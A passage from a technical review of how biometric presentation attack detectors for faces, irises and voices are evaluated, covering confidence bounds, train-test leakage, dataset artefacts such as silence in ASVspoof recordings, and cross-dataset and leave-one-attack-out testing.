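The same applies to the perfect result that Zhang and colleagues report on CASIA-MFSD. The dataset has 450 attack videos and 150 genuine ones, again from 50 people. Even if the test included every video and all were independent, the bounds would be 0.7% for missed attacks and 2.0% for rejected genuine users. If results depend mainly on the person, both bounds are at least 5.8%. Averaging over three training runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't add people to the test.

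Testers can allow for dependence by resampling whole groups when they calculate margins of error. Suppose the detector misses all 30 photos of one mask and catches all 30 photos of each of nine others, so its APCER is 10%. If the tester resamples individual photos, the 95% range is about 7% to 13%. If the tester draws ten masks at random, with replacement, and includes all 30 photos each time a mask comes up, the range is 0% to 30%. The wider range is the right one for a claim about masks of this type, because only one mask in the sample fooled the detector.

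Genuine presentations are naturally grouped by person. Attacks can be grouped by both wearer and mask, since several people may wear the same mask and one person may wear several. The tester then needs to resample both wearers and masks. More recordings of the same people and objects help only a little. For example, each of NIST's 747 videos has a matching still image from the same event, so the stills and videos together don't amount to 1,494 independent presentations.

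### Leakage between training and test data

Dependence within the test set makes an error rate look more certain than it is, and dependence between the training and test sets can make the rate itself too low. If the same mask appears in both sets, the detector can learn to recognise that particular mask, and the result can be mistaken for an ability to detect masks in general. A shared person or recording session causes a similar problem, because the detector may learn how one person's genuine skin looks or what the lighting was like when the researchers recorded the attacks.

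Suppose a detector misses 2% of images of masks it trained on and 30% of images of new masks. If 90% of the test images show masks from the training set, the reported APCER is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, even though an attacker who makes a new mask gets past the detector 30% of the time.

Splitting video frames at random almost guarantees leakage. If a researcher takes five frames from each video and randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training, the chance that the training set contains at least one other frame from the same video as a test frame is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Feng and colleagues take five frames per video but avoid this problem by training and testing on different datasets.

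The usual precaution is to split by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. For their auxiliary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues picked 5,000 people from a large dataset and put all images of 4,000 of them in the training set and all images of the other 1,000 in the test set. Costa-Pazo and colleagues also divided people, not videos, when they had to create new splits. But splitting a small dataset this way leaves very few independent groups. CS-MAD has only 14 people, so the 30% they assigned to the test set is about four people. Zero errors on four people would give an upper bound of 53% on the error rate.

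Splitting the data by person can still leave the same mask, printer or room in both the training and test sets. To measure how well the detector handles new masks, a tester has to keep every image of a test mask out of training, whoever is wearing it.

Test labels can also influence a detector when its developers use test results to choose settings. Jiang and colleagues tried their method with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 learned components on one of their nine tests, training on CASIA-MFSD and testing on another dataset, SiW-Mv2. HTER ranged from 10.1% to 16.8%, and they kept eight components, which gave the lowest error. Because the 10.1% is the best of five results on the same test data, it is probably somewhat lower than the error on new data would be.

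With the other three training datasets, their HTER on SiW-Mv2 was between 24% and 29%. The choice of setting probably does not explain most of that difference, because another method, MEFAS, also did much better after training on CASIA-MFSD (14%, against 35% to 41% with the others). Choosing the number of components on development data would have avoided any doubt about its effect.

### What a larger sample leaves unknown

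With a fixed threshold, independent groups and no leakage, a tester can make the estimate for an attack type as precise as the budget allows. If STCON's algorithm caught 20,700 independent silicone mask images instead of 207, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.014%, but it would still apply only to silicone masks like those in the test.

The same algorithm missed 13% of NIST's Type 1 attacks and 19% of its Type 4 attacks. Nobody could have predicted those rates from the silicone mask results, however many masks NIST had photographed. Confidence intervals cover the uncertainty from testing a limited number of presentations of the same kind, but not the uncertainty about kinds of attack missing from the test.

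A tester can't validly apply the rule to attack types instead of images, because the rule assumes a random sample and there is no fixed population of attack types to draw one from. If a detector reliably caught nine types out of nine, the formula would give an upper bound of 28% on the share of all types that the detector fails to catch, but that bound would be unjustified.

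## How a detector scores well by learning features of the dataset

The measured error rate can be far too low when researchers collect or process the attacks differently from the bona fide presentations. The detector can learn to recognise that difference, which doesn't help it detect attacks made anywhere else. This can happen even if testers freeze the threshold, collect thousands of independent samples and keep everyone in the test set out of training.

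### From a difference in collection to a low error rate

Suppose a developer films 1,000 genuine users at home and 1,000 people holding up printed photos in a laboratory. A blue curtain hangs behind most of the laboratory recordings. It appears in 90% of the attacks and, because a few users happen to own one, in 5% of the genuine recordings. The printed photos also have a faint texture from the printer. The detector can pick it up in 80% of the attacks, but it also finds something similar in 20% of the genuine recordings. If the curtain and the texture occur independently within each class, the recordings divide up like this:

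| What the recording shows | Attacks | Genuine | More common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain and texture | 720 | 10 | Attack |
| Curtain only | 180 | 40 | Attack |
| Texture only | 80 | 190 | Genuine |
| Neither | 20 | 760 | Genuine |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled recordings. If both kinds of error count equally, the best decision in each row is the more common class, so the model should call every recording with a curtain an attack and every other recording genuine. That gives 150 errors in 2,000, or 7.5%. A model that used only the texture would make 400 errors, or 20%. Once the model uses the curtain, adding the texture doesn't change any of its decisions.

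If the developer holds back some of these people for testing, the curtain hangs behind the test attacks too, and the error rate is again about 7.5%. But real attackers hold up their photos at home, where they are no more likely than anyone else to have a blue curtain behind them, so the detector misses 95% of attacks.

The curtain is a dataset artefact, a property that separates the two classes only because of how the developer collected the data. The rule "curtain means attack" is a shortcut, meaning that it works only as long as the artefact is present.

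Experimenters can also create a shortcut on purpose. *Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on detectors of synthetic speech. The researchers applied MP3 compression to the genuine recordings in both the training and test sets but not to the fakes, and the EER was 0%. When they instead compressed only the fakes in the test set, the EER rose above 99%, because the detector had learned that compressed speech was genuine.

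### Artefacts, avoidable signs and inherent traces

A detector may be right to use something other than the face or voice itself. If the image shows the edge of a sheet of paper and the fingers holding it, that is good evidence of an attack, since genuine users don't hold up pictures of themselves. But an attacker can hide this evidence by moving the photo closer to the camera until its edges are out of view.

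Other signs come from the attack method itself. A replayed voice has passed through a loudspeaker, and a synthetic voice may contain irregularities from the software that generated the sound wave. An attacker can't remove these inherent traces without changing the method. Some are more inherent than others, since a better loudspeaker distorts the voice less and a new synthesizer may not have the old one's faults.

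Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, make a similar distinction for synthetic speech and define it in formal causal terms. They separate traces of the synthesis itself from side effects of a particular production process, such as unnatural silences or a standardised volume. They put the effects of a phone line or audio codec in a third category, because these have nothing to do with whether the voice is real.

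The same low error rate can therefore mean different things, depending on what the detector relies on. If it relies on an artefact of the dataset, the error rate is worthless outside that dataset. If it relies on a sign that attackers could avoid, the error rate should hold against careless attackers. If it relies on a trace inherent to the attack method, the error rate should hold against anyone who uses that method.

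### Silence in the ASVspoof 2019 data

The best-documented artefacts are in the datasets of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake voices. One part of the 2019 dataset simulates attacks that use replayed recordings, and the other contains synthetic and converted speech, which researchers supply to the detector as files. These files bypass the microphone, so they are not strictly presentation attacks, but a detector can learn artefacts from them in the same way.

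Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine files in the synthetic speech part tended to have much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. They trained a small neural network on only the duration of each file's opening silence. Without any information about the voice, it reached an EER of 15.1% on the test set, or about 85% accuracy. Its EER on the development set was 31%, because fewer of the attack types there had such distinctive silences.

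Müller and colleagues then tested three larger networks that received the audio itself and had EERs of 5.9% to 8.3% on complete recordings. When they trimmed the silence at both ends, or used random 2.4-second excerpts so that the opening silence was not reliably present, none had an EER below 19%, which is worse than the small network that received only the duration of the silence. Giving the larger networks this duration as an extra input did not improve their results, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

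RawNet2, one of the official comparison systems for the 2021 challenge, showed the same pattern. Its EER on the 2019 test set rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when it was trained on trimmed recordings instead of complete ones. On the 2021 synthetic speech data, trimming raised the EER from 10.4% to 27.4%. These systems are old, and their error rates don't show how well current detectors work. The results still matter for reading research from that period, because many published comparisons used the same data.

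In the simulated replay recordings, long silence suggested an attack, whereas in the other part of the 2019 dataset it suggested a genuine voice. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, trained the same network once on the first four seconds of each replay recording and once on the last four. The EER was 10.8% with the first four seconds and 6.0% with the last four. When they looked for the reason, they found that the fake recordings tended to end in longer silence than the genuine ones.

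### What trimming removes

Trimming silence also removes the faint background noise and traces of the microphone recorded in it. Speech synthesis software is unlikely to imitate these perfectly, as Müller and colleagues point out, so a detector could legitimately use them. Müller and colleagues object only to silence durations that differ between genuine and fake recordings, and recommend distributing silence evenly between the two if a dataset includes it.

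The rise in RawNet2's EER from 3.6% to 15.5% therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much it relied on the artefact, because some of the rise may come from losing real evidence. A mismatch between training and test data can also affect the EER, since a detector trained on trimmed recordings may handle untrimmed ones badly for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The table gives EERs from three experiments in which researchers removed silence at different stages. Shim and colleagues removed all silences longer than 50 milliseconds, including those between words, while the other two groups removed silence at the ends of recordings.

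| Experiment | No trimming | Training only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chettri and colleagues, simulated replay | 6.0% | 11.2% | 19.8% | 12.9% |
| Müller and colleagues, synthetic speech | 7–8% | – | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| Shim and colleagues, synthetic speech | 1.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% | 18.7% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because the training and test recordings match. In the experiment by Shim and colleagues, the mismatch from trimming only the training data nearly doubled the EER compared with trimming both sets. But even with matching data, the error rate was two to thirteen times as high as without trimming.

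*ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the challenge organisers' report, gives some evidence of what the detectors lost when silence was removed. It uses a cost measure that also counts the speaker recognition system's errors, and on which a detector that gives no useful information scores 1. Removing the silence between words raised the cost only slightly, to 0.471. Removing the silence at the start and end of recordings raised it to 0.908, almost as high as the 0.961 from removing all silence.

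If the detectors had mainly used background noise, the pauses between words should have helped them too. The large effect of the two ends fits better with a shortcut based on how the files begin and end. This isn't proof, though, because the pauses between words may be too short to contain much noise.

It is also debatable whether the short silences are an artefact. Speech synthesis systems usually produce no silence at the start or end, partly because developers trim their training recordings. A missing pause is then a real consequence of using such software, and might catch an attacker who submits the output unchanged. But anyone can add half a second of room noise with a free audio editor, so a bank that relied on this cue would have very little protection, whether or not the cue is an artefact.

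### Tones, clicks and zeros in real replay recordings

The 2017 edition of ASVspoof used real replay attacks, recorded from loudspeakers, so it falls within presentation attack detection. The dataset also had artefacts. In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm found that genuine files began with digital silence, a run of samples exactly equal to zero, which was missing from the replayed files. A microphone in a room always picks up some noise, so the zeros almost certainly came from the recording equipment or later processing. Chettri and Sturm showed that manipulating this cue could fool detectors.

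The organisers released a corrected version 2.0. For *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) then listened to every recording in its training and development sets and inspected the waveforms. They found some remaining digital silence, along with other giveaways in the first fraction of a second. The table shows how many files contained each one.

| At the start of the file | Genuine, training | Replayed, training | Genuine, development | Replayed, development |
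|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone keypad tone | 0% | 46% | 0% | 17% |
| Click | 36% | 2% | 24% | 0% |
| More than 10 ms of exact zeros | 19% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A detector that flagged every file with a keypad tone would catch 46% of the training attacks with no false alarms, but an attacker replaying a stolen passphrase has no reason to include the tone. The clicks and digital silence also occurred in the final test set, where 41% of the genuine files began with a click and 10% with digital silence, so a detector that had learned to treat them as signs of genuine speech could benefit again.

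More than 60 papers had used the 2017 dataset by then, and one reported an EER of 0% on both the development and test sets of the first version. That result should have prompted someone to check whether the detector used the zeros, although it doesn't prove this on its own.

The recording equipment was another possible giveaway. According to *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (Chettri, Mishra and colleagues, 2018), all 1,508 training attacks in the first version were made with the same recording device, and nearly all came from two combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder. A network trained on such data can reduce its errors by learning what that device sounds like.

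In one experiment, the training and development sets swapped roles, so the network was trained on the development set. Its EER was 2% on the training set and 39% on the final test set. Artefacts shared by the training and development sets could explain the gap, but so could unfamiliar speakers, rooms and loudspeakers in the final test set.

### Repairs to the speech datasets

The organisers of the 2021 challenge prepared hidden test sets with all the silence removed, and researchers still use them. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026), for instance, includes them among its four test sets so that detectors cannot use silence to improve their scores.

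The next edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), uses crowdsourced speech from far more speakers than before, recorded in varied acoustic conditions. Its training set has about 400 speakers, compared with ten in 2017. This makes it less likely that all the recordings in a class share one room or microphone. The organisers also trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in the test recordings.

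To see whether such changes worked, Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties of each recording and compared their distributions in genuine and fake speech. In the 2019 data, the properties related to silence separated the two classes strongly in both the training and test sets. In the ASVspoof 5 test set, this separation had nearly vanished, but the organisers left the differences in silence and loudness in the training set. A detector can therefore still learn the shortcut from ASVspoof 5, although using it no longer improves the detector's test score. This makes the error rate much more informative, but developers still have to deal with the shortcut.

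Other dataset builders now look for known artefacts before release. *STOPA* (2025) presents a dataset for tracing synthetic speech to the system that produced it. The paper checks the silences, peak volume, duration and energy of the recordings, then standardises the volume and removes silence from the ends.

Repairs can introduce new artefacts. If a researcher trims every file and then cuts or pads it to a standard length, the position of the cut may differ between genuine and fake recordings. Müller, Sperl and Böttinger (2023), in *Complex-valued neural networks for voice anti-spoofing*, dealt with this by taking a random two-second segment from each trimmed file. They tested their detector on the In-the-Wild dataset, whose creators tried to prevent shortcuts during collection by matching each fake with a genuine recording in a similar style. For example, they matched a fake Barack Obama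 speech with a real one.

All of these measures work only if someone suspects the right cue. The organisers of the 2017 challenge knew about the zeros when they produced version 2.0, but that version still contained the keypad tones.

### Photos with and without hands in view

For faces, the clearest measurement is of how much detectors rely on a sign that attackers can avoid. Most of NIST's images of printed and replayed photos showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Ngan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on versions zoomed in far enough to hide both. The table gives the share of attacks that some of the algorithms missed in the impersonation task when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images.

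| Algorithm | Edges and hands visible | Edges and hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ID R&D (001) | 0% | 0.5% |
| ID R&D (000) | 0% | 1.1% |
| Idemia (011) | 0% | 2.8% |
| Alice Biometrics (001) | 0% | 22% |
| HyperVerge (002) | 0.1% | 15% |
| CyberLink (002) | 1.6% | 60% |
| PXL Vision (001) | 37% | 19% |

The first four algorithms all have a miss rate of zero on the ordinary images. A buyer who saw only that column would have no reason to prefer one over another, yet an attacker who hides the edges would get past one of them 22% of the time and another 0.5%. CyberLink's algorithm stands out because it had the lowest miss rate of all on two of the undisclosed attack types. In the evasion task, the lowest miss rate for photos rose from 0.9% to 6%.

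Ngan and colleagues write in their summary that error rates rose for all algorithms. Their full results include some exceptions, such as PXL Vision's algorithm, but these had already missed about a third or more of the ordinary photos.

CyberLink's algorithm may have relied mostly on hands and paper edges, but zooming also changes the size of the face and the visible detail in the print. An algorithm from Trueface.ai failed to process 31% of the ordinary photo attacks and all of the zoomed ones, which suggests that some software could not handle such close views at all. PXL Vision's results improved, possibly because zooming made the texture of the paper or screen easier to detect. To isolate the effect of hands and edges, a tester would have to hide them without changing the face.

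The developers never had NIST's images, so they can't have trained their algorithms on quirks of NIST's collection. Anything the algorithms had learned about hands and frames came from other data or from design choices. A detector also doesn't need to see hands or frames to do well, since the better ID R&D algorithm missed only about 7 of the 1,417 zoomed attacks.

### Thinner evidence for cameras, backgrounds and compression

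Outside speech, warnings about true dataset artefacts are easier to find than measurements of their effects. Czajka and Bowyer call biased data a common pitfall in iris detection. Their examples include using different camera settings for genuine eyes and attacks, and having more women in one class than in the other. Women are more likely to wear mascara, so a detector could learn to associate dark eyelashes with the class that has more women. They give no figures for how much either problem has affected published error rates.

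The IIITD Iris Spoofing dataset is a plausible real case. It includes printed irises digitised with an office flatbed scanner, while the genuine images used with it came from iris cameras. A detector could separate the two by learning the characteristics of the scanner, which no attacker would use. This difference in the data is not enough to show whether any detector did so.

Detectors could learn similar shortcuts from backgrounds, resolution and compression in face data, and from image size or finger pressure in fingerprint data. Few studies are comparable to the silence experiments, especially for fingerprints. One reason may be that silence is easy to study, since researchers can measure it as a single number and trim it without altering the speech. They can't remove a camera's effects from a face image as cleanly.

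A detector can do poorly on a new dataset even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. A new camera, for example, can blur or distort a real trace of the attack. Rubio and colleagues stress that such changes in conditions reduce the performance of almost any model, including one that has learned the right features. Lorenz and colleagues' best face detector did far worse on datasets it had not been trained on, and shortcuts may well have contributed, but the drop alone doesn't prove that they did.

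### Why more data with the same bias does not help

When a detector fails on new data, developers often collect more training data. This can make the problem worse if the new recordings have the same artefact. Rubio and colleagues found that adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to the 2019 one increased the differences between genuine and fake speech in silence and some measures of loudness. The combined set was larger and more varied, but it also made the shortcut easier to learn.

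In the curtain example, a million more recordings from the same homes and the same laboratory would leave the proportions in every row of the table unchanged, so the best rule would still be to look for the curtain. The developer needs attacks recorded without the curtain. If people record some of the attacks by holding up photos in ordinary homes, with the curtain behind only 5% of them, the texture starts to affect the decisions once these home attacks make up more than about 16% of all attacks. Below that share, most recordings with texture and no curtain are still genuine.

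Suppose the developer films half of the attacks in ordinary homes. The best rule is then to flag any recording that shows the curtain or the texture. The table compares how the two detectors perform on data like their training data and in use.

| Attacks in the dataset | APCER, test | BPCER, test | APCER, in use | BPCER, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filmed in the laboratory | 10% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
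| Half filmed in ordinary homes | 10.5% | 24% | 19% | 24% |

The second detector has an HTER of about 17% on its own test set, compared with 7.5% for the first. A developer who relied on those figures would choose the first detector, which misses 95% of real attacks.

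## Testing on attack types and datasets left out of training

A developer can catch some of these failures before launch by testing the detector on data unlike what it was trained on. Researchers usually do this by leaving either one attack type or a whole dataset out of training.

### The two procedures

Suppose a tester has printed photos, replayed videos and silicone masks, and wants to know how a detector would cope with masks if it had never seen one. The steps are:

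1. Remove every mask from the training and development data.
2. Train the detector on the photos, the replays and some of the bona fide presentations.
3. Set the threshold on the development data.
4. Test on the masks, together with bona fide presentations by people who were not in the training data.
5. Put the masks back, leave out the photos instead, and train a new detector from scratch. Continue until every type has had its turn.

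Leaving out one attack type at a time gives one APCER for each type, each from a different trained model. Nobody would deploy these models, because developers would train a real product on every attack type available. The test measures how well a method of building detectors works on unseen attacks, meaning types missing from the training data.

In a cross-dataset test, the tester trains the detector on one or more datasets and tests it on another that a different group collected. The cameras, lighting, rooms, people, printers and screens usually all change at once. The attack types may also change, but they often stay the same.

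| Test | Attack types | Cameras and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test within a dataset | Same | Same |
| One attack type left out | New | Usually the same |
| New dataset with familiar attacks | Same | New |
| New dataset with unfamiliar attacks | New | New |

Leaving an attack type out of training does little to expose a shortcut that works for all the attacks. In the blue curtain example, the detector would catch masks filmed in front of the curtain even if it had never seen a mask in training. A cross-dataset test would expose this shortcut, but when the cameras and the attack types both change, the error rate alone doesn't show which change caused the errors.

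### The 2022 iris study

In *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), Boyd, Speth and colleagues left one attack type out of training at a time, on an unusually large scale. They combined 26 existing datasets with new images, for a total of 800,206. Of these, 341,416 were duplicates, because new iris datasets often include older ones. A researcher who trained on one public dataset and tested on another without checking for duplicates could easily have tested on some of the training images.

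The remaining 458,790 images covered genuine eyes and seven attack types. Of these types, computer-generated irises are an injection attack, and diseased eyes need not involve any intention to deceive. Boyd and colleagues tested on 5,331 genuine images from the 2020 LivDet-Iris contest, whose organisers had collected them separately from the training data.

The researchers compared five detectors. Two of them, RegionalPAD and OSIPAD, feed hand-designed measurements of texture into standard classifiers. The other three, DACNN, D-NetPAD and the researchers' own VAEPAD, are neural networks. The researchers also built ensembles, which combine the scores of OSIPAD, D-NetPAD and VAEPAD.

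When all seven types were in the training data, the best ensemble missed 0.09% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.02% of genuine images. The table shows how the same ensemble did on each type when that type was left out of training. In those tests, it wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of genuine images.

| Attack type left out | Attack images | Attacks missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass or plastic eyes | 277 | 59% | 97% |
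| Textured contact lenses | 27,372 | 99.9% | 16% |
| Printouts of eyes with textured lenses | 1,899 | 99% | 74% |
| Diseased eyes | 1,537 | 97% | 78% |
| Eyes of dead people | 2,259 | 55% | 83% |
| Other paper printouts | 16,393 | 85% | 36% |
| Computer-generated irises | 10,000 | 98% | 36% |

Boyd and colleagues base much of their discussion on accuracy, but a detector that accepted every image would be 95% accurate on the glass and plastic eyes and 16% accurate on the lenses. The share of attacks missed is above 50% for every attack type.

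No method did well on all seven attack types, though they failed in different ways. At one of the two thresholds tested, D-NetPAD caught most of the artificial eyes and most of the eyes of dead people, but missed 75% of the printouts and 99.8% of the lenses. RegionalPAD missed only 10% of the printouts, but it called almost everything an attack, including 98% of genuine eyes. An ensemble with a different rule for combining the scores had a more useful result on printouts, missing 20% while flagging 10% of genuine eyes, but it missed 84% of the lenses.

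The mix of data may explain some of the failure on lenses. About 89% of the genuine training images came from the University of Notre Dame, and so did 70% of the lens images. With the lenses left out, almost every Notre Dame image in the training data was genuine. A detector could have learned to associate the university's cameras with genuine eyes and so accepted the lenses. The study did not test this possibility.

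Boyd and colleagues also trained the detectors on all seven attack types and tested them on the full LivDet-Iris 2020 set, which was new data but contained almost only familiar types of attack. D-NetPAD missed 12% of the attacks, compared with 0.2% at the same threshold in the test on familiar data. New attack types were much harder for D-NetPAD than the new dataset. When one type was left out of training, it missed between 38% and nearly 100% of attacks of that type, depending on the type.

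These detectors are old, so their error rates don't show how well current iris detectors work. The study is still a good example of how a method can look almost perfect on familiar attack types and fail on all others.

### Grouping face data by attack, device and conditions

In 2019, Costa-Pazo and colleagues proposed a way to separate the changes that a cross-dataset test of face recordings mixes together. Their framework, GRAD-GPAD, combines ten datasets and uses a common set of labels for the attack (print, replay or mask, subdivided by print quality, screen resolution or mask material), the capture device, the lighting, and the size of the face in pixels. A tester can then leave out one device or one range of face sizes across all ten datasets.

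The table gives HTERs for their colour-and-texture detector and their image-quality detector.

| Left out of training and used for testing | Colour and texture | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all categories in both sets) | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| Digital cameras | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Phones and tablets | 9.1% | 21.1% |
| Webcams | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| Large faces | 8.3% | 24.5% |
| Small faces | 25.5% | 30.0% |

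Small faces are clearly the biggest problem for the colour detector. Knowing this is more useful to a developer than knowing that the detector has a poor average on a new dataset, because an app can ask users to move closer to the camera.

The separation is incomplete because webcam recordings come from particular datasets with their own rooms and people, so leaving out webcams also removes those rooms and people from training. Costa-Pazo and colleagues attribute the poor webcam results to low image quality, but differences between the datasets could have contributed. Their test of adverse conditions changes camera quality, attack quality, mask material and lighting together, so a failure on it is as hard to interpret as an ordinary cross-dataset failure.

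Researchers can also test specific changes within a single dataset. OULU-NPU, a dataset of photos and replays filmed with phones, has four standard tests of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues report that their detector, DINOFAS, had an ACER of 1.7% in new surroundings, 1.9% with new printers and screens, 0.2% with a new phone camera, and 2.9% with all three changes. When they trained it on three other datasets and tested it on OULU-NPU, its HTER was 7.8%, a higher error than in any of the four standard tests.

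### The four-dataset face test

Most recent face papers use the same cross-dataset test, usually called MICO or OCIM after the initials of its four datasets: MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack (the I is for Idiap, which made it), CASIA-FASD (also known as CASIA-MFSD) and OULU-NPU. Researchers train on three of the datasets, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been the test set. Papers usually give the average of the four HTERs as the main result.

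Many current detectors build on foundation models, large neural networks that have already learned general visual features from huge collections of images. Feng and colleagues compared 15 pretrained models on this test. Average AUC ranged from 76.6% to 96.3%, and the best model was a version of DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels. They added extra training techniques to it to make their baseline detector.

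The table compares this baseline's HTERs with those of DINOFAS, DINO-VPT (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026, in *DINO-VPT*), and four slightly older methods whose results Feng and colleagues list.

| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-VPT | 9.1% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| DINOFAS | 3.8% | 7.6% | 17.3% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
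| DINOv2 baseline | 8.9% | 4.5% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| GAC-FAS | 5.0% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| FLIP | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| CFPL | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| I-FAS | 0.3% | 0.04% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The three best methods, FLIP, CFPL and I-FAS, use models trained on images paired with text. I-FAS has about 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for the DINOv2 baseline, so it needs far more memory and computing power. Ibrahim and colleagues say DINOFAS has the lowest average error among the methods they compare, but those don't include FLIP, CFPL, I-FAS or GAC-FAS.

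Small differences in this table mean little because the papers don't all choose thresholds the same way. The gap between 1.3% and 9% is probably too large for threshold choice to explain.

Training on fewer datasets makes the test harder. When Feng and colleagues trained only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, their baseline had an HTER of 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% on OULU-NPU. Earlier image-only methods had HTERs of at least 15% on both. The source of the training data matters too. DINOFAS had an average HTER of 21.4% on the four datasets when Ibrahim and colleagues trained it only on computer-generated faces.

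### Wider tests with more kinds of attack

Several 2026 papers test detectors on datasets beyond these four. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector, TAR-FAS, on one large dataset, CelebA-Spoof, and tested it on 11 others. Its average HTER was 7.5%, compared with 11.3% for I-FAS. TAR-FAS's HTER ranged from 0% on CASIA-MFSD to 18.0% on HiFiMask, a dataset of realistic masks on which I-FAS had an HTER of 28.2%.

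New attack types weren't always harder to detect than familiar ones in a new dataset. TAR-FAS had HTERs of 2.1% and 3.5% on two mask datasets that, according to Zhang and colleagues, contain kinds of attack absent from CelebA-Spoof. Its HTER was 14.5% on OULU-NPU, which has only prints and replays. I-FAS had an HTER of 14.9% on OULU-NPU after training on CelebA-Spoof, compared with 1.7% in the four-dataset test. A low cross-dataset error therefore applies only to the method, training data and test data that produced it, and a developer who retrains the method on other data can't assume the error will stay low.

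Jiang and colleagues set a harder task. In eight of their nine tests, they trained on one of the four common datasets and tested on either HQ-WMCA, which has ten broad kinds of attack, or SiW-Mv2, which has 14 attack types. Both include masks, makeup and unusual glasses. Their detector had an average HTER of about 22% on each dataset, the lowest of the 16 methods they compared. Its errors after training on CASIA-MFSD were concentrated in makeup and in attacks that leave most of the genuine face visible, such as paper glasses.

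FoundPAD, another detector built on a foundation model, had an average HTER of about 10% on the four-dataset test, as listed by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, its HTER was 49% on SiW-Mv2 and 48% on HQ-WMCA, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The increase can't be attributed to the new attack types alone, because FoundPAD was also trained on one dataset instead of three.

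Three of the 2026 papers report results on SiW-Mv2, with very different training data:

| Detector | Training data | HTER on SiW-Mv2 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOFAS | SiW-Mv2 without the attack type tested | 4.3% (average of 14 tests) |
| TAR-FAS | CelebA-Spoof | 11.7% |
| Detector by Jiang and colleagues | One of the four common datasets | 22.3% (average of 4 tests) |

The detectors differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. But the order is what one would expect, since DINOFAS was trained on genuine faces and 13 other attack types from the same dataset, while the third detector was trained only on prints and replays from elsewhere.

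### What a good result proves

The four common datasets contain mainly printed photos and replayed videos. I-FAS's average HTER of 1.3% is good evidence that the method can recognise photos and screens filmed with unfamiliar cameras. The test includes no silicone masks, so the result doesn't show whether the method can detect them. Papers often describe such results as generalisation to "unseen domains", which a reader could easily take to include unseen attacks.

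Leaving an attack type out of training is a weaker test if that type resembles one that stays in. When Ibrahim and colleagues left paper masks out of SiW-Mv2, DINOFAS had an HTER of 0%. But the training data still had printed photos, paper glasses and several other kinds of mask, so neither paper nor masks were really new. Its highest HTER was 19.6%, on "funny eye" glasses.

Boyd and colleagues were more careful to leave out related attack types together. They had a separate category for printouts of eyes with textured contact lenses, and whenever they left either printouts or lenses out of training, they left out this category too. When they tested on the combined category, they removed all three from training. A tester working with faces could similarly leave out all masks at once, or everything made of paper. The choice of groups has a large effect on the result, and a claim about unseen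 attacks is weaker the more closely the omitted attacks resemble any in training.

Developers can also add simulated examples of the omitted attack type to the training data. Gallin-Martel and colleagues trained DINO-VPT on digital attacks, such as deepfakes, and tested it on prints and replays, then did the reverse. During training, they altered some genuine images to look like the omitted type and labelled them as attacks. For the test on prints and replays, they added colour distortion and the wavy patterns that appear when a camera films a screen. The average ACER was 0.63% with these simulated attacks and 16.6% without them.

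Simulating attacks is a sensible way to build a detector, and the 0.63% result shows that it can replace real examples of known attacks. But Gallin-Martel and colleagues had to know which attacks were coming, and they adjusted the amount of simulation to suit each test. For an attack that nobody has thought of, the 16.6% is probably the better guide, and even that may be optimistic.

Repeated use of the same benchmarks is another reason for caution. CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack date from 2012, MSU-MFSD from 2015 and OULU-NPU from 2017. Researchers have compared methods on them ever since, so they have had many chances to tune their designs to the test data. Methods that do badly are also less likely to be published or built on.

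Suppose a team tries 13 versions of a detector that all have a true HTER of 12%, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 13 will score about 10.3% on average. If the team publishes only that result, the detector's HTER will appear about 1.7 points lower than it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues report results on four datasets for DINOFAS and 12 variants with a different model size or with some part changed or removed. The published version had an average HTER of 9.1%, while the variants' averages ranged from 11.4% to 16.3%. They could have got these results by choosing the design on the test data, or by fixing it beforehand and running the variants only to show what each part contributes. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the design. Running the final version once on a dataset they hadn't used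 during development would help to show which they did.

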